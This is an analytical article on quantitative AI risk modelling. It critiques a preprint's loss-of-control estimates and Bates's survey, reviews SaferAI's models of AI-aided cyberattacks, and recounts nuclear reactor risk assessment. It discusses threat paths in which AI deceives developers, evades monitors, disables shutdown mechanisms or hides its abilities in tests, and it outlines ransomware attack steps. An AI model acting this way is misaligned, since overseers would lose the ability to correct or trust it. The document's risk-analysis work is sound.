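| AI's values become impossible to correct | 0.12 | Reviews of its values 0.55, monitoring 0.50, alignment methods 0.45 | 1.49% |
| AI disables its shutdown mechanisms | 0.14 | Hardware failsafe 0.65, kill switches 0.60, limits on computing power 0.40 | 2.18% |
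| People misuse AI | 0.10 | Access control 0.45, international rules 0.55 | 2.48% |

The six products add up to 12.4 percent. The published median is slightly higher because some of the ranges extend further above the most likely value than below it. For example, the chance that AI deceives its developers ranges from 0.15 to 0.30, and its most likely value is 0.20.

Adding the products is correct only if no two threats ever cause a loss of control in the same future, which the preprint assumes. But one AI system could easily seek power, deceive its developers and disable its shutdown mechanisms. If the six paths are independent instead, the formula for an OR gate gives 11.8 percent, so the preprint's assumption makes little difference to the result.

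The right side of the bow-tie has six possible consequences, with further safeguards against each. In the worst, AI marginalises, disempowers or kills humanity. This happens only if three of these safeguards all fail. Their failure probabilities are 0.70, 0.65 and 0.50, so the chance of this outcome is 0.124 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.50, or 2.8 percent.

The preprint also gives an average severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10, describes it as conditional on loss of control, and concludes that safeguards would limit most of the harm. But the severity formula multiplies by the 12.8 percent chance of losing control, so 1.85 is an average over all futures, including those in which nothing goes wrong. Without that factor, the same inputs give about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds six consequences that could happen together.

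### Inputs inferred from other people's totals

The preprint's table of inputs has a note on the source of each number. The notes for 12 of the 23 inputs behind the 12.8 percent estimate state that there is "no direct quote" for the value. The note for containment reads "No direct quote for 50-70% barrier range but inferred from LessWrong (2020)". The cited page, from an online forum, describes role-playing experiments in which a person playing an AI tried to talk a guard into releasing it. Some guards gave in, but the experiments don't measure how often the containment of a real system would fail.

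Another note, "Median 5% extinction risk implies ~18% for power-seeking", is wrong because a 5 percent risk of extinction is compatible with power-seeking in 6 percent of futures or in 90 percent, depending on how often people stop it. A third note attributes "Shutdown resistance ~65% in power-seeking AIs" to Carlsmith, but the two premises to which he gave 65 percent are about when people will be able to build advanced systems and about trillion-dollar failures.

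In several notes, the preprint derives inputs from published estimates of the total risk, such as the 5 percent median above and the philosopher Toby Ord's 1 in 10 for unaligned AI. It then presents its result as agreeing with expert estimates. That agreement is weak evidence for the result, because the experts' estimates helped determine the inputs.

### Why the interval is so narrow

The simulation draws each input from a triangular distribution, in which probability rises steadily up to the most likely value and falls steadily after it. Every safeguard's range extends exactly 10 percentage points on either side of its most likely value, which is a confident estimate given that most of these safeguards don't exist yet.

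Drawing the inputs independently then narrows the result much further. In each simulated future, some inputs are above their most likely values and others are below, so the errors partly cancel. The typical error is about a fifth of the value for each of the six products, but about 9 percent for their sum. The effect grows with the number of paths. If an analyst divided the same total risk among 24 equal, independent paths instead of six, each with the same typical percentage error, the sum's typical error would fall by about half without any new evidence.

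Suppose instead that one unknown factor moves all 23 inputs together, so that when one is at its 5th percentile, they all are. Entering the 5th percentile of every input then gives the 5th percentile of the total. The chance that containment fails falls from 0.60 to 0.53, the chance that AI deceives its developers falls from 0.20 to 0.17, and so on, which gives a total of 6.4 percent. Entering the 95th percentiles gives a total of 23.5 percent.

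The table compares these results with two cases in between. Except for the published figures, the values are recalculated from the preprint's ranges, and those in the middle three rows are approximate.

| How the inputs vary | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, as published | 11.3% | 14.4% |
| Independently, recalculated | 11.1% | 14.9% |
| One value for each safeguard, otherwise independently | 10.8% | 15.2% |
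| Every pair of inputs has a correlation of 0.5 | 8% | 20% |
| All together | 6.4% | 23.5% |

The last interval is more than five times as wide as the published one, although the input ranges are the same. Complete dependence is as unrealistic as complete independence, so the best answer is probably between them. None of these intervals allows for mistakes in the model's structure, and the model has no leak term for threats it leaves out.

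The third row corrects an inconsistency in the model. The 17 entries for safeguards describe only 11 different safeguards. Limits on computing power and alignment methods each appear under three threats, while monitoring and international rules each appear under two. Because the simulation draws a value for each entry separately, limits on computing power could fail 32 percent of the time against one threat and 48 percent against another in the same simulated future. A safeguard may work better against some threats than others, but chip smuggling, which the preprint's notes mention, would weaken limits on computing power against every threat.

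Giving each safeguard a single value widens the interval only modestly. Most of the possible widening comes from factors that affect several safeguards at once, such as how capable AI becomes. Jackson and colleagues write that most current risk models assume independent inputs and that this is "rarely justified". For example, an AI model that is good at creating malicious software is probably also good at helping it evade detection.

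The preprint acknowledges that it assumes safeguards fail independently and so might underestimate the chance that they fail together. It still describes its narrow intervals as a sign of robustness, but they show only that repeated runs of the simulation give similar results under its assumptions, not that the true probability is close to 12.8 percent.

### Safeguards that fail together

The last two rows of the table concern dependence between the analyst's errors. If the analyst has underestimated how often one safeguard fails, they have probably underestimated it for the others too. This dependence mainly widens the range.

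The failures themselves can also depend on one another, which changes the central estimate. For the threat that AI deceives its developers, the model multiplies the three safeguards' failure probabilities of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.45 to get a 13.5 percent chance that all three fail. But an AI system that can fool the people monitoring it may also have fooled the people who trained it to accept correction.

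A common-cause node can represent this. Suppose there is an even chance that AI turns out to be far better at evading control than its developers expect. If it does, the three safeguards fail with probabilities of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75. If it doesn't, they fail with probabilities of 0.35, 0.20 and 0.15. The averages are the same as before, but the chance that all three fail is

0.5 × (0.85 × 0.80 × 0.75) + 0.5 × (0.35 × 0.20 × 0.15) = 0.26

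This nearly doubles the risk from deception, from 2.7 to 5.2 percent, and raises the total from 12.4 to 14.9 percent. If the safeguards against each threat failed together as often as their individual rates allow, the six products would add up to about 38 percent. Dependence could also lower the total if, for example, developers who noticed one safeguard failing strengthened the others.

### Copulas and the number of pairs

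To add a common-cause node, the analyst has to name the reason for the dependence, which other people can then dispute. The node also requires more inputs. In the example above, three failure probabilities became six, plus the probability of the common cause. If the same cause affected all 23 inputs, the model would need 47 numbers, and 23 of them would be estimates for a world in which AI evades control unusually well.

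A copula is a function that links separate distributions without changing any of them. It suits cases in which the analyst expects two inputs to vary together but can't say exactly why. The most common kind, the Gaussian copula, works as follows:

1. The computer draws two random numbers from normal distributions with a chosen correlation.
2. It converts each number into a percentile.
3. It looks up that percentile in each input's own distribution.

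With a high correlation, one draw might put the failure probability for alignment methods at the 90th percentile, which is 0.51, and the one for monitoring at the 84th, which is 0.54. Across thousands of draws, each input still has its original triangular distribution, but high values tend to occur together.

The analyst also has to choose a copula. A Gaussian copula makes the most extreme values of two inputs almost independent unless the inputs are perfectly correlated. It may therefore understate the chance that every safeguard is near its worst at the same time, the case that matters most for a catastrophe.

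A model with n inputs has n(n − 1)/2 pairwise correlations, so five inputs have 10, ten inputs have 45, and the bow-tie's 23 inputs have 253. Jackson and colleagues warn that modelling dependence can add parameters so uncertain that they defeat its purpose. They see the effort needed to model dependence well as a strong argument for using fewer inputs.

An easier method is to use one correlation for all the pairs and show the result for several values, as in the table of intervals. The analyst could also ask experts how they would change their estimate for one safeguard if they learned that another fails more often than they thought. Their answers would be rough, but ignoring the question means assuming a correlation of zero.

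### One survey and two averages

Sampling uncertain inputs can also seem to lower an estimate. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), Alex Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. They answered six questions similar to Carlsmith's premises, assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence. Their average answers were 97.2, 72.8, 62.5, 85.1, 57.0 and 87.2 percent, which multiply to 18.7 percent.

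Bates then picked one respondent's answer to each question at random, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why nobody has seen signs of alien civilisations. About half of the simulated results were below 3 percent, and about one in 20 was 50 percent or more. The essay's headline estimate was 1.6 percent.

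Bates explains the drop by noting that high answers can't cancel low ones in a chain. If four steps are at 60 percent and one is at 10 percent, the product is about 1 percent even if the sixth step is certain. This explains why so many of the results are low, but it doesn't show that the average probability is low.

For independent inputs, the mean of the product equals the product of the means. Suppose X takes each value xᵢ with probability pᵢ, and Y takes each value yⱼ with probability qⱼ. The mean of their product is the sum of xᵢyⱼpᵢqⱼ over all the combinations, and this sum factorises:

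E(XY) = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢyⱼpᵢqⱼ = (Σᵢ xᵢpᵢ) × (Σⱼ yⱼqⱼ) = E(X) × E(Y)

Suppose two steps each have a probability that is equally likely to be 10 or 50 percent. The four possible products are 1, 5, 5 and 25 percent. Their mean is 9 percent, which is also the product of the two steps' mean probabilities (30 percent each), but their median and geometric mean are both 5 percent. An analyst who reported 5 percent instead of 9 would have lowered the estimate by choosing a different average.

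The same thing happened in Bates's model. The arithmetic mean of the simulated results was about 9.6 percent, and multiplying the arithmetic means of the six sets of answers gives 9.7 percent. The 1.6 percent comes from the geometric mean of the simulated odds, which gives much more weight to very low results. The original 18.7 percent also used geometric means of odds, but took them at each step before multiplying. Most answers to the individual questions were high, so averaging them this way raised the figure.

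The dependence between each person's answers also affected the result, because random mixing ignores it. Bates later multiplied each person's own six answers together, so the two methods can be compared.

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from different people mixed at random | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Each person's six answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Keeping each person's answers together nearly doubles the arithmetic mean. Some people skipped questions, so the two rows don't use exactly the same data, but that probably doesn't explain a difference this large. Bates calls the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters".

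The 1.6 percent also depends heavily on a few very low answers. When Bates removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric mean rose to about 7 percent.

### Credences about chances

Readers of the essay objected that uncertainty about a probability becomes part of the probability. For example, someone who is 40 percent confident that the chance of an event is 70 percent, and 60 percent confident that it is 45 percent, should give the event a probability of 55 percent. By the same rule, if 5 percent of Bates's simulated worlds have a risk of 50 percent or more, those worlds alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability, so it can't be 1.6 percent.

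Bates replied with an analogy in which an estate agent warns a buyer that a house has a 10 percent chance of catching fire each year. A builder then explains that an electrician named Smith wired some of the houses badly, and that those have a 50 percent chance of fire while the rest have a 1 percent chance. The buyer should now find out who wired the house. The owner of a Smith house should sell it or replace the wiring, while other owners need to do very little. No house has a 10 percent risk, so planning for that risk would be a mistake whoever did the wiring.

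The analogy is a good argument for looking at the whole distribution, but it doesn't support 1.6 percent as the probability of catastrophe. A buyer who has to choose insurance before learning who did the wiring should still use 10 percent. Bates accepted that the arithmetic mean had a reasonable case and said the distribution was the essay's main point.

That distribution may not describe possible worlds. One respondent might think that survival is roughly a coin toss, while another thinks that AI is equally likely to be almost harmless or almost certainly fatal. Both would answer 50 percent, so their answers wouldn't show the difference. The spread of answers mostly measures how much people disagree. To claim that humanity probably lives in a low-risk world, an analyst would have to say what makes a world low-risk, such as alignment being easy, and estimate the probability of that, as analysts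 do when they add a common-cause node to a model.

### Finding the input that matters most

Sensitivity analysis measures how much the result changes when an input changes. In the simplest version, the analyst moves one input from the lowest to the highest value in its range, keeps the others fixed, and records the change in the result. A tornado diagram shows these changes as horizontal bars, with the longest at the top.

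The bow-tie preprint includes such a diagram for five groups of inputs. Moving the chances of the six threats together had by far the largest effect, with the total ranging from 8.2 to 17.9 percent. Both figures are well outside the published interval of 11.3 to 14.4 percent, even though only these six inputs moved, so the interval depends on assuming that the inputs vary independently.

The ranking also depends on how the analyst groups the inputs, because a group of six usually has more effect than a single input. The preprint's groups leave out limits on computing power. The table below includes them, along with the chance of misuse on its own, with all results recalculated from the base case of 12.4 percent.

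| What changes | Total at lowest value | Total at highest value | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of all six threats | 8.2% | 18.0% | 9.8 |
| Limits on computing power | 11.0% | 13.9% | 2.9 |
| Alignment methods | 11.2% | 13.7% | 2.6 |
| Chance that people misuse AI | 11.2% | 13.7% | 2.5 |
| International rules | 11.6% | 13.3% | 1.6 |
| Shutdown mechanisms | 11.8% | 13.2% | 1.4 |
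| Access control | 11.9% | 13.0% | 1.1 |

Limits on computing power have a larger effect than any safeguard the preprint tested. The preprint ranks alignment methods second, after the threats, and recommends investing in them. The difference between these two safeguards' effects is small, and both estimates rest on inferred inputs, so it is not a good reason to prefer one policy to the other. The result does show that a sensitivity analysis can't identify an important input that the analyst never varies.

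The calculation is simpler for a single chain, because halving any input halves the product. The input that contributes most to the uncertainty is therefore the one with the widest range in proportion to its size. Suppose an analyst knows three independent inputs to within typical factors of 1.5, 2 and 10. The product is typically wrong by a factor of 11.5. Learning the first two inputs exactly would reduce that factor only to 10, while learning the third would reduce it to 2.2. The analyst should spend nearly all the research time on the third.

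Changing one input at a time can mislead when inputs depend on one another, because learning one also tells the analyst something about the others. Shapley values, which come from game theory, account for this by averaging each input's contribution over every order in which the analyst could learn the inputs. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether the ranking of inputs stays the same when different experts supply the numbers. A stable ranking suggests that the model is coherent, but the model could still be wrong about the world.

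Bates used another method, comparing simulated worlds with a risk below 3 percent to those with a risk above 35 percent to see which answers differed most. Apart from the question about people deliberately giving AI a catastrophic task, the most informative question was whether a misaligned AI's power would grow until it disempowered humanity. Respondents gave this an average probability of 57 percent, and the 14 who considered themselves experts gave it an average of 76 percent. Bates concluded that research on containing such an AI would reveal more about whether the risk is high or low than research on any other step.

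The most uncertain input is not always the best target for safety spending. If a developer can cheaply halve the chance that monitoring fails, that halves the risk on every path to catastrophe that requires monitoring to fail, even if the failure rate was already known exactly. Research into a very uncertain input might only confirm the current estimate and leave the risk unchanged.

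## A complete case: damage from AI-aided cyber attacks

Cyberattacks suit a causal model better than most AI risks do, because they happen often and cost measurable amounts of money. In December 2025, SaferAI published a general method for modelling AI risks and applied it to nine kinds of attack. Each model estimates expected damage per year in US dollars, first without AI and then with AI systems of increasing ability:

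expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

SaferAI estimated an average amount of damage, not a probability of catastrophe, but it had to define events, split them and find inputs in the same way.

### Nine kinds of attack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, define each scenario by who attacks, whom they attack and how. They rank attackers on RAND's five-level scale, which runs from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, these categories can be combined in 560 ways. SaferAI looked for realistic combinations that had been common in the past and in which it expected AI to help, then refined the list with four cybersecurity experts.

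| Attacker | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Small firms and regional banks | Deceptive emails, then altered invoices |
| One to three criminals | Clinics, law firms, schools | Bought passwords, data theft and extortion |
| One to three criminals | Small and medium firms | Emails that install password-stealing software |
| Ten-person syndicate | Banks, retailers, telecoms | Flooding servers with traffic |
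| Ten-person syndicate | Small and medium firms | Ransomware |
| Ten-person syndicate | Large firms | Ransomware |
| Leading state-level group | Regional electricity company | Sabotage |
| Leading state-level group | Multi-state electricity company | Sabotage |
| Top state unit | Weapons and aerospace contractor | Theft of designs with self-altering malware |

SaferAI selected scenarios in which it expected AI to help, so we can't use the nine models to estimate how often AI helps attackers in general. Adding up their damage estimates also wouldn't give the world's total cyber damage, since each model covers only a narrow part of it.

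### Ransomware without AI

SaferAI published its full baseline for one scenario, ransomware against small and medium firms. A group of about ten criminals breaks into a firm through a known software flaw, steals its files, encrypts the originals, and demands money to restore the files and keep them private.

To estimate the number of groups, SaferAI assumed that 700 affiliates, who rent ransomware from larger gangs, include about 200 ten-person groups. It then estimated that 40 percent of those groups attack firms of this size, 40 percent of those both steal and encrypt files, and 29 percent of those break in through software flaws. That leaves about nine groups, which SaferAI rounded to 10, with a range of 1 to 40.

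The number of attempts was harder to estimate. A group could make about 150 a year, judging by the working days each attempt takes. An estimate based on known successful attacks gives 350, and one based on the single paid ransom a month that might keep a group motivated gives 400. SaferAI chose 200, with a range of 75 to 500. But the two higher estimates assume that 10 percent of attempts succeed, whereas the model's success rate is 6.4 percent. At that rate they would be about 550 and 625, both above SaferAI's range.

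To estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, SaferAI used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and kept the steps where failure would stop the attack. Two preparatory steps always succeed in the model. The probabilities for the other nine are below, each conditional on the earlier steps succeeding.

| Step | What the attackers must do | Most likely chance | 90 percent range |
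|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Break in through the flaw | 60% | 25–90% |
| Execution | Run their own code undetected | 50% | 20–90% |
| Privilege escalation | Gain an administrator's powers | 70% | 25–90% |
| Discovery | Locate valuable files and backups | 85% | 70–95% |
| Lateral movement | Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collection | Gather files worth stealing | 90% | 75–95% |
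| Command and control | Stay in contact with their software | 90% | 80–100% |
| Exfiltration | Copy the files out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Impact | Encrypt files and disable backups | 80% | 60–90% |

Multiplying these chances gives each attempt a 6.4 percent chance of success, so 10 groups making 200 attempts each a year would succeed about 128 times. A success costs the victim about $815,000, made up of $650,000 for recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom (30 percent of victims pay about $550,000). SaferAI rounds this to $0.8 million, which gives total damage of $102 million a year.

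SaferAI compared the ransom part of this result with outside data. If everyone in the ransomware business earned as much as the members of these ten groups, criminals would collect about $600 million a year in ransoms. The company Chainalysis counted $813 million in 2024. This supports the ransom estimate, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the damage. The recovery costs may be too high, because they come from a survey that asked firms about their most serious ransomware attack.

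### A test with three false inputs

A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline model. To test whether this review would catch errors, SaferAI gave one reviewer a version of the ransomware model in which three of the twelve probabilities had false values and false reasons for them. SaferAI warned him that some values might be false but did not say which.

SaferAI had raised the estimates for execution from 50 to 85 percent and for privilege escalation from 70 to 90 percent, and had cut the estimate for collection from 90 to 25 percent. The reviewer disputed all three changes. He didn't expect collection to be a serious obstacle for attackers, but he called the other two estimates only "a little high" and suggested 60 percent for execution, still above the original 50.

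The result is encouraging, but the test was small and he had been warned to look for errors. SaferAI published his comments on only the three false inputs, so readers can't tell how often he objected to genuine ones. The test does show one advantage of splitting an estimate. Together, the false values would have lowered the overall success rate only from 6.4 to 3.9 percent, and a reviewer who saw just the overall rate might well have accepted it.

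### Asking about an AI that does not exist yet

SaferAI then asked how each input would change if attackers had AI. It described a hypothetical AI system by the hardest task it could solve in a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. A typical question was how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain type of malware if it had full access to an AI that could solve tasks up to the difficulty of task X. Solving a task meant succeeding more than nine times in ten. Experts were to assume that the AI could also solve all the easier tasks but would usually fail at harder ones.

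SaferAI examined more than 20 benchmarks and chose two. Cybench has about 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. SaferAI ranked them by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench contains real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. It has no reliable measure of difficulty, so SaferAI had a language model rank the tasks and asked an expert to check part of the ranking.

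Each input depends on one benchmark, and some of the benchmarks are only weakly related to their inputs. Estimates of initial access use BountyBench, which is relevant because it tests whether an AI can find flaws in software. Estimates of the chance that a victim pays the ransom use Cybench, because an AI's skill at its cryptography puzzles is some evidence of how well the attackers could encrypt files. Many of the experts found it hard to infer anything about ransom negotiations from that skill.

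SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert made 50 estimates, covering ten inputs at five levels of AI ability, and gave ranges and written reasons. They did this in two rounds of the IDEA protocol. To save effort, SaferAI didn't ask about steps that already had at least an 85 percent chance of success without AI. The exercise still took eight weeks and cost about $10,000 for this one scenario.

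The experts' estimates varied partly because they disagreed about whether AI would bring in new criminal groups. Some thought it would, while others replied that technical skill was not the main barrier. For example, the gang LockBit had required new affiliates to deposit one bitcoin, and victims are more likely to believe threats from a known name. Some experts may also have been inattentive or confused. One expert's estimate for an input with AI was a third of its value without AI, and another gave the same answer at every level of ability.

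### Simulated experts for the other eight scenarios

Repeating this for all nine scenarios would have cost about $90,000, so SaferAI used simulated experts for the other eight. It gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five roles and asked for estimates in a single round. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

SaferAI had tested the approach in several ways, none of which used data on real attacks. Given a description of a Cybench task, the simulated experts could partly predict how long it takes people, and they generally expected more help from an AI that could solve harder tasks. Their estimates also changed sensibly when SaferAI made the attackers more skilled or the defences stronger. In an earlier comparison, the simulated experts agreed closely with only one of two groups of human experts.

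SaferAI also had the simulated experts estimate the ransomware scenario, to compare them with the nine people. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average and never differed by more than 15 percent. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower than the human estimates. These gaps multiply, so if the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage per success were each 70 percent lower, the total would be 2.7 percent (0.3³) of the human figure.

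The instructions may be one cause of the low estimates. The prompt in the *Methodology* includes reminders that AI errors slow attackers down and make failure more likely, and that the language model has been overconfident in the past. In the cyber models, the simulated experts often gave such "operational friction" as a reason for low estimates. If SaferAI used similar wording there, the simulated experts were partly repeating their instructions.

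### Placing a real AI system on the scale

To estimate the damage with late-2025 AI, SaferAI had to decide which level of each benchmark the best systems had reached. On BountyBench, the best published result came from OpenAI's Codex, which had found the flaws in five tasks. These tasks ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. The ranks add up to 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, and adding the 15th makes 120, so SaferAI treated Codex as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. Codex had actually solved two of those 14 tasks and three much harder ones.

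The human experts had judged only five of the tasks, so for their estimates SaferAI used the hardest of those five that was among the 14 easiest tasks overall. Its explanation ranks that task 13th easiest, but its list of chosen tasks ranks it 16th. If 16th is correct, the task is not among the 14 easiest, so SaferAI should have used the task ranked 3rd, and the human estimate for late-2025 AI is too high.

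Cybench scores were easier to convert. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved about 20 of the 42 tasks, and three conversion methods gave nearly the same level.

### The estimated damage

The table below uses the baseline's simple multiplication for all three levels of AI ability in the ransomware scenario. The first column is SaferAI's baseline. The other two use the simulated experts' most likely values, with totals recalculated from them. "Saturates" means that the AI can solve even the hardest tasks that SaferAI selected from both benchmarks.

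| | Without AI | Late-2025 AI | AI that saturates both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Damage per success | $0.82 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Damage per year | $104 million | $258 million | $590 million |

On this calculation, late-2025 AI multiplies the damage by 2.5, mostly by making attempts more likely to succeed. An AI that saturates both benchmarks multiplies it by 5.7, and the larger number of groups then matters almost as much as the higher success rate.

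Multiplying most likely values is crude, and Murray and colleagues call it statistically unsound for combining several experts' answers. Their Monte Carlo simulation, which uses the simulated experts' answers, gives a 90 percent range of $9 million to $1.7 billion a year for late-2025 AI, with a most likely value of $103 million. For saturating AI, the range is $30 million to $2.9 billion and the most likely value is $196 million. The closeness of the $103 million to the $102 million baseline doesn't show that late-2025 AI makes no difference, because the two figures were calculated differently. The baseline is a product of separate most likely values, while the $103 million is the most likely value of a lopsided distribution whose average is much higher.

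The nine human experts expected AI to increase the damage by much more than the simulated experts did, sometimes by more than ten times as much. Their average was higher than at least three-quarters of their simulated results, so a minority of very bad outcomes raised it considerably.

The human experts became less certain as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which makes sense because nobody had yet seen such a system used in an attack. The simulated experts showed no such pattern. Their range for saturating AI is wider in dollars than their range for late-2025 AI but proportionally narrower, with a top about 100 times its bottom, compared with 200 times.

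In seven of the nine scenarios, the models show more expected damage with late-2025 AI than without AI, and the largest proportional increase is for phishing by amateurs. The exceptions are espionage and ransomware against large firms, where expected damage falls. These decreases are probably partly an artefact of the method. Suppose the number of attackers without AI is between 1 and 40, with 10 most likely. SaferAI estimates the average by adding the two ends of the range to four times the most likely value and dividing by six, which gives 13.5. If a simulated expert estimates that AI makes no difference but gives a narrower range of 5 to 15, with 10 still most likely, the average falls to 10, and the model shows AI reducing the number of attackers by about a quarter.

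### Where attacks fail

SaferAI measures the difficulty of each step as −log p, where p is the chance that the step succeeds. These values add up to −log of the overall success rate, so each step's difficulty can be expressed as a share of the total. With the most likely values without AI, execution has the largest share (25 percent), followed by initial access (19 percent), lateral movement (16 percent) and privilege escalation (13 percent).

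SaferAI's own analysis uses the full ranges and reverses the last two, ranking privilege escalation as a bigger obstacle than lateral movement. This is probably because the range for privilege escalation extends down to 25 percent, which lowers its average. With late-2025 AI, lateral movement is the bigger obstacle according to the human experts' answers. With saturating AI, initial access becomes less of an obstacle, while privilege escalation and lateral movement become relatively more important.

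A firm could take this as a reason to spend more on dividing its network into separate parts, so that intruders can't spread. That would be sensible even if the dollar estimates were far off. But the two steps are so close that their ranking depends on whether the analyst uses the most likely values or the averages, so the ranking is weak evidence for choosing between defences.

### When AI outgrows the benchmarks

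Cybench scores were already rising quickly before SaferAI published its models. GPT-4o solved 12.5 percent of the tasks in May 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20 percent in early 2025, and later that year Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 55 percent of those it attempted. If scores keep rising at that pace, the late-2025 estimates will soon be out of date for the best systems, and the estimates for saturating AI will describe them better.

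Once an AI can solve the hardest task, further progress can't change the estimate, so the model would give the same damage estimate for two systems above that level even if their abilities were very different. SaferAI's selection rule excludes benchmarks on which the best systems score near the maximum. SaferAI would need harder tests and new expert estimates to extend the scale. It is also working on adding other evidence, such as attacks on simulated company networks and records of real incidents.

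### What the models leave out

SaferAI acknowledges that the models treat the inputs as independent, apart from their links to the benchmarks and to earlier steps. But each simulation run draws all its inputs from the same expert, which preserves some of the connections between that expert's answers.

SaferAI's models assume that defences stay fixed however capable AI becomes. SaferAI justifies this by arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders, but over several years the assumption would tend to exaggerate the damage. The models also assume that attackers can get past any safeguards on the AI, which would tend to exaggerate it further. However, SaferAI sets the leak term to zero and omits entirely new kinds of attack, which would tend to understate the damage. Nobody knows whether these errors cancel out.

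SaferAI has not checked the models against data on real incidents, and it advises against using the exact figures to make decisions. Its ransomware model implies that each group will make substantially more attacks once AI saturates BountyBench. This prediction should be testable, because SaferAI expects the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice. It would still be hard to attribute the increase to a particular level of AI ability, because AI and crime would both be changing.

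A more basic limit for estimating catastrophes is that the models give expected damage. In the ransomware scenario, the yearly total comes from about 128 separate successful attacks, so damage in most years would be fairly close to the average if the inputs were right. A 2 percent yearly chance of power grid sabotage causing a $5 billion blackout also has an expected damage of $100 million, but most years would have no damage. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extreme events separately and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that damage exceeds a given amount.

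### Why the method transfers poorly to loss of control

SaferAI is now applying the method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The *Methodology* suggests that it should also work for loss of control, because those scenarios have an actor, a series of steps and measurable harm too. But the method starts from the damage that attackers cause without AI and estimates how much AI adds. Loss of control can't happen without AI, so its baseline is zero, and multiplying zero by any factor gives zero.

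Murray and colleagues describe a similar problem with new kinds of cybercrime. If amateurs have never attacked a uranium-processing plant, the baseline numbers of attackers and attempts are both zero. The analyst then has to justify an absolute number of attacks, which is much harder than judging whether AI will double an existing number. Estimates of the risk from loss of control have this problem with every input.

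Benchmarks are also less informative about loss of control. A criminal's motive is clear, so the main question is what AI would enable the criminal to do. With loss of control, the analyst also has to estimate what the AI system itself would try to do, and hacking puzzles don't measure that. A system might also hide its abilities during tests, which would make every input based on those tests too low. The *Methodology* predicts that this possibility would outweigh every other parameter in a model that included it. SaferAI is now taking a very different, more qualitative approach to loss of control.

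## Testing an estimate when the event has never happened

SaferAI can compare its ransomware figures with next year's attacks, but nobody can check the probability of an AI catastrophe that way. Suppose an optimist puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 1 percent, a pessimist puts it at 10 percent, and a reader finds them equally credible. If the catastrophe happens, the odds are 10 to 1 that the pessimist had the better estimate. If more than twenty years pass and it hasn't happened by 2050, the reader's confidence in the optimist should rise only from 50 percent to 52 percent (0.99 divided by 0.99 + 0.90).

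Engineers once had the same problem with nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle. Accidents later gave them something to compare their estimates with.

### Estimating a meltdown before one had happened

The earliest attempts to calculate the risk of a reactor accident went badly. According to a history published by the NRC, experts refused to give a probability for a 1957 government report because a number would suggest that the probability could be known. In the mid-1960s, a contractor calculated the probability of a catastrophic accident as between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run for an average of about 700,000 times the age of the universe between such accidents. The government never published the work. Its staff understood that much of the error came from overlooking common causes of failure, such as the same bad maintenance on two pumps.

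The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also called WASH-1400, was far more thorough. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed about 60 people for three years at a cost of $4 million. They drew event trees to find the sequences of failures that could melt a reactor's core, and fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail. The inputs came from data on pumps, pipes, valves and human errors. To estimate deaths, they modeled 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and nearby population.

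Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and said their accident probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of five. They admitted that they couldn't prove they had included every possible accident, but thought a missing one was unlikely to change the total much.

At the time, American reactors of these types had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. By the rule of three, that record showed only that the rate was probably below 1 in 67 per reactor-year. That limit is about 300 times the team's estimate, and any reassurance beyond it came from the model.

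### The 1978 review and the NRC's partial retreat

Congressman Morris Udall complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, and the NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) approved of the method but could not tell whether the study's estimate of the probability of a core melt was too high or too low. They were certain only that Rasmussen's team had made the error range too narrow, and they couldn't say by how much.

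The reviewers had found that the team did not allow for operators who improvise during an accident, as operators had during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant, which made the estimate too high. The team had also treated common causes of failure poorly, which made it too low. The reviewers doubted the team's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk. The report was also so hard to follow that outsiders struggled to check any calculation from start to finish.

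In *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, the interviewer asked Lewis whether the findings might be right but impossible to verify by measurement, and Lewis replied, "That's exactly right."

Other reviewers did judge whether the study's estimate was too high or too low. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which compares the Lewis review with the electricity industry's own reviews, estimates that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and its error range 13 times too narrow. Experts who read the same report could therefore agree that its error range was too narrow but disagree about whether reactors were safer than it estimated.

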